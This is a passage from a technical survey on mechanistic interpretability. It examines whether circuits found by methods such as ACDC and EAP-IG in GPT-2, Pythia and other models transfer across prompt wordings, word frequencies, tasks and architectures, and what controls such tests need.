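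The two clusters in GPT-2 share many components, including head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers in the human IOI circuit. But the signals that steer this head point in partly opposite directions in the two clusters. In the BABA example that Franco and colleagues examined, four heads mark the second name as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to that mark. This mark doesn't help in ABBA sentences, where the answer is the first name, and there the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

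The same contrast appears across languages. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by template structure and then, within each cluster, by language.

A circuit can work on another circuit's prompts even when the two fall in separate clusters. Rai and colleagues found transfer in one direction between the same two name orders in GPT-2 Small. Their ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, well below the BABA circuit's 0.85. But their BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. EAP-IG identifies which edges matter but not what signals they carry, so the same edges can carry different signals for the two orders.

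### Circuits that specify token positions

Averaging over token positions can hide differences, as can averaging over prompts. Most automated methods use a graph in which each edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. If an edge raises the right answer's logit by 0.4 at the second "John" and lowers it by 0.4 at the final "to", its total effect is zero and the search may discard it. If an edge matters at only one position, keeping it in the circuit also includes its activity at all the others.

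*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends EAP to score each edge separately at different positions. This is straightforward when prompts have the same length, but in ordinary data the fifth token might be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. The method uses a schema to divide each prompt into spans that have similar roles across prompts. For IOI, a schema could have one span for the first name and another for the place, whether that is "store" or "train station". A language model can write the schema and apply it to the data. The resulting circuits have a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods.

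A schema solves the alignment problem, but someone still has to decide which spans play the same role. In the entity-binding example, a span for "the object asked about" would group the first and last objects together, although Qwen appears to handle them differently. Specifying positions can also lower a circuit's score, as Miller and colleagues found when they restricted the Docstring circuit to the positions in its description.

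### Why reworded datasets can give similar circuits

Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. When they paraphrased the prompts and reran EAP-IG, the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799, compared with 0.561 under bootstrap resampling. Wu and colleagues cite the Méloux paper as showing that paraphrases can produce "dramatically different circuits". That seems inconsistent with the average, though individual cases may differ more and the Méloux paper has since changed.

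The two results are compatible because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that a dataset usually contains several templates. Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset use mechanism A and half use mechanism B. The circuit averaged over the dataset will contain the main edges of both. If a paraphrased dataset has a similar balance, its circuit will contain the same edges, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits will be close to 1. But a circuit from one A prompt and a circuit from one B prompt could still share no edges, which would give an index of 0.

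Circuit size matters too. Many of the circuits in the Méloux study had fewer than 30 edges, so they contained only the highest-scoring edges, which may be the ones that different phrasings share. The circuits of Rai and colleagues contain 5% of all edges, including many near the cut-off. Their index was only 0.58 even between two halves of the same variant, so their figures for different variants are not directly comparable with 0.799.

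High overlap under paraphrasing therefore shows that the search gives repeatable results on datasets of that kind. Showing that the circuit works on each phrasing separately requires a transfer test.

### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) report the strongest evidence that a circuit's components carry over to new prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested the manually discovered IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeat both names. One variant, DoubleIO, inserts "Mary was happy" into the usual prompt, just before John gives away the drink, and another, TripleIO, adds a further sentence about Mary. The algorithm attributed to the circuit discards repeated names, so it should have no way to choose "Mary".

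| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit's share of the model's | 90% | 129% | 259% |

When "Mary" also occurs twice, the circuit still chooses the right name with near-perfect accuracy, while the full model becomes less certain. Nainani and colleagues trace the circuit's apparent generalisation to the way the test ablates the rest of the model. In the circuit's description, only the second "John" has a path into the heads that detect repetition. The test replaces the signals on all other paths with averages, including those that would show the repetition of "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John" and suppresses that name every time.

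In the full model, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this by-product of mean ablation S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. By the ordinary standard of circuit transfer, the original circuit fails on both variants because it no longer reproduces the model's behaviour.

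They then searched for new circuits by hand, using the procedure of the original IOI study. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. DoubleIO needed 10 more edges to carry information from the second "Mary", and TripleIO needed 20, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits' edges. The new circuits recover 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. They perform the task less well than the original circuit does, but they describe the model more accurately.

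This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small reuses the same heads when a name occurs more often. But the new searches covered only that kind of change, and they extended a circuit the researchers already had. A reused head can also receive different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for one name mover in the two name orders.

An automated search on nearly the same prompts gives partly similar results. One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants adds a clause such as "Mary was talking on the phone", which repeats the second name, as DoubleIO does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on ordinary prompts scores 0.61 on this variant, slightly above the 0.56 of the variant's own circuit. The ordinary circuit does not outperform the model, probably because its edges apply at every token position, so they cannot carry the repetition of "John" while blocking that of "Mary". The variant's circuit scores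 0.55 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary circuit.

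## Seventy-five circuits for one copying task: different edges, same computation

When two searches return different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or it may be using one that several sets of edges can reproduce. Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing only how common the words in the prompts were.

### One task at four word frequencies

In the Literal Sequence Copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. In shortened form, the prompt is "A B C D … A B C" and the correct answer is "D". The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

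Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models, and formed four frequency bands from low to very high. Each band has 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of lengths. The most common words in a band occur about 3.5 times as often as the rarest. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency.

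The study ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three runs per model in each condition, each with new words and prompts, produced 75 circuits. Each model's threshold was chosen on the control condition and applied to every band, so separate tuning cannot explain differences between bands. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest copies correctly only 30–67% of the time, which makes its circuits harder to interpret.

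### How much the circuits differed

Circuits from the same frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, compared with 0.763 and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, and its confidence interval excluded zero in each. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the variation appears between runs on the same band.

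In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to be bigger. In Pythia-1.4B they had 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words, though the size differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words, an impression Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization.

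### Whether the differences matter

To test it, they started from a strict core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

| Model | Accuracy of strict core | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
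| Pythia-160M | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.124 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Edges that served only one band would have a ratio near zero. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but judging by their figures, they appear to have added all of the band's edges outside the core. In every model, the gain on the same band equals the difference between the strict core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the full circuit's accuracy is 0.879, which is 0.755 above the core's. They also report that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The table is therefore better evidence that whole circuits transfer than that unique edges do.

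The unique edges on their own reach an accuracy of about zero, and only 1–2% of them recur in all three runs. So they look more like by-products of the search than parts of a mechanism for rare or common words.

A less strict core, made up of edges that at least three of the five conditions share, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70M, while the strict core recovers only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Each band has its own version of this larger core, but in Pythia-1.4B these versions overlap more than full circuits do, with a mean pairwise Jaccard index of 0.656 compared with 0.366. The strict core still contains the familiar copying machinery, including all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied.

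The averages obscure a sizeable difference in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits found on the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the two rarer ones, where the rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the bigger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges. That is plausible, but it means some of these circuits are not interchangeable as they stand.

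Adding edges from the band under test also gave a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, since it disappeared with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation. The evidence for this is weak, because the three largest models could hardly perform the task at all with zero ablation. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger than with resampling but too uncertain to be significant.

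### Swapping internal states between bands

In a separate test that did not use circuits, Makou and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from another band's prompt, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. Models above 70M parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands.

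The internal representations are exchangeable, but these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the stream may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format. Swaps in the first few layers had no effect because the information about the target had not yet reached the final position. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the swaps are.

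In Pythia-1.4B, predictions of rare words formed about seven layers later than predictions of common ones. The extracted circuits showed nearly the same delay as the full model, so a single circuit can handle both kinds of word, even though their predictions form at different layers.

### Scoring edges or whole components

These comparisons depend on scoring only the edges that ACDC selected. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. In an edge-level evaluation, B receives A's clean signal, while C and D receive the corrupted one. In a source-level evaluation, all three receive the clean signal, because A is the source of at least one selected edge.

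Source-level evaluation can therefore credit a circuit with connections it does not contain. It also can't distinguish between circuits with the same source nodes. A circuit containing only the edge from A to B would get the same score as one containing only the edge from A to C.

The largest difference was in Pythia-1.4B, where the strict core had an accuracy of 0.124 at edge level and 0.974 at source level. However, the strict core is a deliberately incomplete subgraph. The full ACDC circuits in that model already reached 0.879 at edge level, so they had much less room to improve.

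Keeping extra edges can lower a circuit's score, as it did for the human-identified IOI circuit in tests by Miller and colleagues. A source-level score is best treated as the score of a different, larger circuit.

### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A method that never detects separate mechanisms would also conclude that all these circuits do the same thing. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy what came after it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

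In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the later layers destroyed copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. These ablations showed, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components. ACDC then found circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.789 between runs on the same rule and 0.211 between runs on different rules. The ratio of gains was 81–97% across frequency bands but about −6% across rules.

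So the procedure can detect a clear separation. It might still miss a subtle one, because the researchers excluded the seventh model, whose memorised answers also relied on attention. Mechanisms that share components are probably common in language models.

They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject from a given frequency band, even though a noun of the opposite number was closer to the verb. In another 75 circuits, the ratio of gains was 94–99% across the three bands matched for word length, and edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as those from repeated runs on one band. The replication therefore confirms that different edges can do the same job, but gives little sign that frequency affects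 which edges ACDC selects. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer was reversed in four of the five models.

In the copying study, the transfer test could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, the test would also miss differences in the positions where rare and common words use the same edge. A follow-up with EAP-IG found that the bands distributed importance over positions slightly differently, but it did not test whether this mattered. The study also could not detect different features passing through the same component.

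The result also covers only a narrow range of variation, because every copying prompt had the same structure. When Rai and colleagues varied complexity, syntax and domain, many circuits failed to transfer.

### Why several subgraphs can do the same job

If either of two edges is enough, a greedy search removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness needs every edge into AND gates and ADDERs, but only one edge into each OR gate. A model with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2^10, or 1,024, such circuits, all sharing the same AND and ADDER edges.

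Makou and colleagues found evidence of such borderline choices by ranking ACDC's edges with EAP-IG. If ACDC's circuit had 1,000 edges, for example, an EAP-IG circuit of the same size would exclude any edge ranked below 1,000th. By this standard, EAP-IG would exclude between 59% and 84% of edges unique to one band, compared with 20–32% of edges in the strict core. A small change in the prompts could easily change whether ACDC includes these low-ranked edges.

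Some redundancy appears only after an intervention, as with the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Ablating the main name movers also makes the negative ones push against the answer less. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers during factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for individual heads on ordinary pretraining text. It found self-repair in many later layers of several models, though the effect was imperfect, noisy and uneven between heads. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), earlier work traced part of this self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a sparse set of neurons.

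Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and ablating it causes a backup to add 1.5. The measured effect is only 0.5, but it would be the full 2.0 if ACDC had already removed the backup. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether to attribute responsibility to the component that acts in the intact network or to the one that takes over.

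Makou and colleagues say their results support the claims that the search is unstable and that several small subgraphs suffice. They say the results do not settle whether the model contains several complete routes to the same answer, which is harder to show. Their ablations suggest that at least some parts are hard to replace. When they removed a circuit's edges and kept everything else, copying accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, so in those cases the rest of the model could not do the task.

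### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternatives. Their method searches repeatedly for sheaves, their term for subgraphs that can do the task with all other edges set to zero. Each new search penalises edges that an earlier search selected.

Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. The researchers call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs on other grammatical tasks and on Docstring. Across 20 searches on IOI, only 11 edges appeared in every result, and they conclude that there is no common core.

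Their own experiments give some reason to doubt that. The 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%. Removing either large subgraph also left the rest of the model at about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other subgraph's edges remained. If the two subgraphs were independent routes, removing one should not disable the other. The few edges they share probably matter a great deal.

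However, the three edges are not essential in every setting. When the researchers banned them and searched on mixed IOI prompts, they could not find a subgraph with accuracy above 80%, but when they searched on each name order separately, they still found small subgraphs that worked well.

The three-edge result also shows how little a circuit needs to pass an accuracy test. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This head is one of the negative name movers in the human IOI circuit. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it can no longer attend to one name more than another. It probably lowers the logit of every name in the prompt, and lowers the repeated name's logit twice. This shortcut would usually give the right answer, but it is very different from the algorithm attributed to the full model.

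Circuits found for the same task can differ partly because they are required to reproduce very little of the model's behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when the training objective was only to choose the right name, and 0.34 when it was to match the model's full output distribution.

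### When valid explanations conflict

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine a unique value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards of validity. If two incompatible explanations meet those standards, the standards give no reason to prefer either.

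They tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Each perfect circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they still found 159 ways to locate the algorithms in the network, all of which passed the usual intervention tests perfectly.

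As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These networks are an extreme case, because XOR has only four combinations of inputs and many formulas fit them. A language model has to produce outputs for far more inputs, which could rule out many alternatives, but Méloux and colleagues point out that someone would have to demonstrate this.

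Their finding is also more troubling than that of Makou and colleagues. The copying circuits have different edges but appear to carry out one algorithm, whereas the XOR explanations describe different algorithms. Repeating a search can reveal differences in edges, but it cannot settle which algorithm the network uses, because even a search that returned the same circuit every time would leave hundreds of ways to interpret it.

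### What one circuit can explain

A faithful circuit shows that its edges are sufficient for a behaviour under a given ablation, but not that they are the only sufficient set or that the model relies on each of them. Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know every route that can produce it, because blocking one may activate another.

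The parts that recur across searches are a better guide to how the model performs the task than any single result. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh data, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results. They report that combining runs raised accuracy by about five points, but they attribute the gain to majority voting in one place and in another to merging all the edges, which would help simply by making the circuit larger.

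Voting can also remove a function the model needs. Suppose any one of ten edges is enough for that function, and each of three searches keeps one of them at random. The searches will choose three different edges 72% of the time. No edge then has a majority, so the combined circuit lacks a function that each separate circuit had.

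## New tasks: whether a discovered circuit is specific to its task

A component that appears in every search for one task may also appear in searches for every other task. If ablating the addition circuit harms a model's answers to science questions as much as ablating the science circuit does, the search has found parts that the model needs in general, and they reveal little about how it adds. A faithfulness score can't detect this problem, because general-purpose parts also help a circuit reproduce the behaviour.

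### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this test on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B.

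For each task, they scored the parts of the model on 1,000 prompts, one prompt at a time. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which modifies the gradient by treating attention patterns and some other nonlinear steps as constants. They kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that made the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They did this once with whole components (heads and MLPs) and once with single neurons inside the MLPs. Finally, they zero-ablated the circuits and measured accuracy on separate prompts, using three measures:

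- Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. It is the extra loss of accuracy divided by the model's original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the loss on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

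If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing each of the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 68 points, the specificity gap is 2 points.

| Circuits | Consistency (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 90.7% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 61.1% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
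| Neurons, EAP-IG | 2.5% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 3.7% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on any one prompt.

The component circuits have small gaps because they overlap, mostly in their MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's addition circuit has 24 components, all MLPs, and shares an average of 20 with the circuits for other tasks. The model has only 26 MLPs, so a search that ranks them near the top will return almost the same circuit for any task. Llama 3.2 3B's addition circuit contains 29 heads and all 28 of the model's MLPs.

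A model that has lost nearly all its MLPs is unlikely to do any task well, so the specificity gap could hardly be large. A random control of equal size is also impossible for addition in Gemma 2 2B, because the circuit contains 24 MLPs and only two remain outside it. Any control from outside the circuit must have removed fewer MLPs, and the necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect that difference.

RelP's circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain between 4 and 11 of the model's 26 MLPs, and their specificity gap is 13.1 points. This fits the idea that including too many MLPs in a circuit hides its specificity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RelP's gap is close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models.

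### Ablating the shared and exclusive parts separately

To locate any task-specific parts, Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into a shared core, the components found only in the first circuit, and those found only in the second. They ablated each set separately, this time using only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt.

Ablating the shared core did the most harm. For every task except addition, ablating the components exclusive to that task did it no more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and type. A component can therefore appear in only one task's circuit without being important to that task. Addition also stood out when the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, which made its circuit specific in most models.

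Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant parts that can't support the task alone. Another possibility is redundancy, since a head with backups, like the name movers in GPT-2 Small, could be specific to IOI and still look unimportant in this test. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only if the model's top answer changes.

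A further experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests that averaging over prompts can leave out the parts that determine the answer. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second ablation also removed several times as many features, so the two results are not directly comparable.

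### Shared components as reusable steps

A model may also use some of the same steps for different tasks. The circuits for those tasks would then overlap even if the search method worked correctly.

Li and Subramani found that all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 22 components, made up of 19 MLPs and three attention heads. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the three heads as attention sinks, which attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text and probably do little for any particular task. In the revised version, two of the three heads are different, and only one of the three clearly shows this pattern. Another directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. It may pick out the relevant words in all three tasks, though its attention alone doesn't show what it does with them.

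Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provide stronger evidence of reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which compares IOI with Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the pencil's colour. They traced both circuits with path patching, which measures one component's direct effect on another. Of the 32 attention heads in the top 2% by importance for either task, 25 (78%) were in the top 2% for both.

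The shared heads also appear to have the same roles. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, such as the second "John" or the second "pencil", and later mover heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these two steps. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, three other heads steer them towards the right colour.

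GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the higher accuracy alone is not evidence of reuse. Changing only the negative mover, which directly lowers the wrong colours' logits, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This second result is more informative because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, which is the interaction the IOI circuit predicts.

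Two comparison tasks indicate that the 78% overlap is unusually high. The Greater-Than circuit in the same model shares 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects and 3 with IOI. A circuit for naming capital cities shares 4 of its 16 components with both, and all four are mover heads. Li and Subramani found similar overlap between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, but most of it came from MLPs, whereas the 78% figure counts only attention heads.

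In larger models, a head may play the same role on two tasks but be among the most important heads for only one of them. IOI and Colored Objects share five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL play the same role on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover.

Tasks can also share heads because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or might only help produce the answer. The paper warns against assuming either that heads will be reused in a new setting or that they won't.

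### A search procedure trained on other tasks

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch on every task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy to find circuits in GPT-2 Small, then applies it to behaviours it was not trained on.

The first version of the paper tested only one new task, docstring completion. After training on induction and IOI, the policy chose one attention head to ablate at each of 50 steps. Its score was the most that ablating any chosen head harmed the task, minus how much ablating that same head harmed the prediction of ordinary text. The policy scored 1.467, compared with 1.395 for random choices and 2.175 for the best available head.

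When the policy could try five heads at each step and keep the best, its score rose to 2.103. But this allowed up to 250 trials in a model with 144 heads, while the random baseline had only 50. Random choices might have done about as well with as many trials, so this result is very weak evidence that the method transfers.

Khadka makes a better case in the revised version, training a policy to prune edges on twelve behaviours and testing it on seven others. For each new behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. The policy then prunes these in several runs, and Khadka keeps the most faithful circuit. On a simple syllogism, the unchanged policy found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826. After 80 rounds of further training on that behaviour, the circuit had 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92.

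The next table compares the methods on five behaviours, with a target faithfulness of 0.9. It gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets. The training behaviours included IOI but not the first three in the table, whose policy results include the further training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
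| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Capitals of countries | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, and the policy's circuits for those nine were typically about four times as large. The policy also uses more computation overall. ACDC needed between about 3,400 and 20,000 model runs per behaviour. The policy needs about 2,500, plus about 40,000 for further training on each new behaviour. Its original training took about another 600,000.

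The best evidence of transfer is a comparison with policies that Khadka trained from scratch on each of the seven new behaviours. After 200 rounds, these policies still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those the pretrained policy produced after 80 rounds, and usually no more faithful. This suggests that the pretrained policy had learned something general about pruning.

The choice of behaviours limits this conclusion. Khadka preselected 3,000 edges because this was enough to reach 0.9 on every behaviour in the study. Induction would have needed about 16,000 edges, so Khadka left it out. The results on the seven behaviours therefore support transfer only to tasks whose important edges EAP-IG already ranks highly, and only within one small model.

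Khadka also found that random subgraphs of the same size were unfaithful, and calls this a test of specificity. The test shows that the selected edges are not arbitrary, but a circuit made of general-purpose parts would also pass. Only ablating each circuit and testing the model on other tasks could show whether the circuits are specific in Li and Subramani's sense.

### Controls for a new task

Random circuits used as controls should match the discovered circuit in size and in their mix of heads and MLPs. If the method searches only a preselected set of edges, the random edges should also come from that set, because drawing them from the whole model would give the method credit for the preselection too. When a circuit contains nearly all the MLPs, no matched control exists, and the researcher needs a smaller circuit or finer units.

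Tests that ablate a circuit and measure performance on other tasks should include at least one unrelated task and one that has the same answer format but requires a different computation. They should report each loss in accuracy as a share of the model's original accuracy above chance. The five models in Li and Subramani's study scored between 57% and 88% on Boolean logic, where guessing gives 50%, so even a fall to chance would be a drop of only 7 to 38 points. Prompts for the comparison tasks must also stay out of the discovery data, since EAP-IG can merge the circuits of two tasks into one that works on both.

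Held-out prompts should include new wordings and sentence structures as well as new names or numbers. The researcher should choose the threshold and circuit size before using these prompts.

If ablation harms all the tasks equally, the researcher also needs evidence that the test could have detected a difference. Makou and colleagues got this evidence by training small models on two rules that used different components. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits' large specificity gaps show that the six tasks differ in ways the test can detect.

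## New models, architectures and units of analysis

Even if the task stays the same, a search designed for GPT-2 Small can fail on a new model, because it relies on four conditions:

- Components add their outputs to a shared stream, so an edge can carry one component's contribution separately from the rest.
- The model has separable parts, such as attention heads, whose outputs software can read and replace one at a time.
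- Every input has a contrasting partner that lines up with it position by position.
- The number of edges is small enough for the search to be affordable.

Larger language models generally meet the first two conditions but not always the others. EAP subtracts activations at each token position, so the clean and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens. Whether they do depends on how the model splits text. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested, and left Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic task because those models split numbers into digits. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT library discards mismatched pairs by default, which can narrow the dataset. Some formulas also need adapting for newer models. CircuitKIT's version of CD-T, for example, only approximates rotary position embeddings and gated MLPs, which GPT-2 lacks.

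The computation needed for circuit discovery rises quickly with model size. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and 111 times as many parameters. ACDC runs the model once per edge, so it would need roughly 13,000 times as much computation on CodeLlama-13B if the computation per run grows in proportion to the parameters. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by using attribution patching to discard most of the graph and Edge Pruning to search what remains. They report that this is 46% faster than the baseline algorithms and equally faithful. On IOI, it also keeps the S-inhibition heads, which attribution patching alone drops when the circuit has to be very small.

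Other architectures require new definitions as well.

| | GPT-2 Small | Mamba | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Heads and MLPs | Whole layers, or parts of a layer | Heads and MLPs |
| What moves information between positions | Attention between tokens | A short convolution and a running hidden state | Attention between image patches |
| Corrupted input | A sentence with a changed word | A sentence with a changed word | A photograph with the object painted out |

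### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

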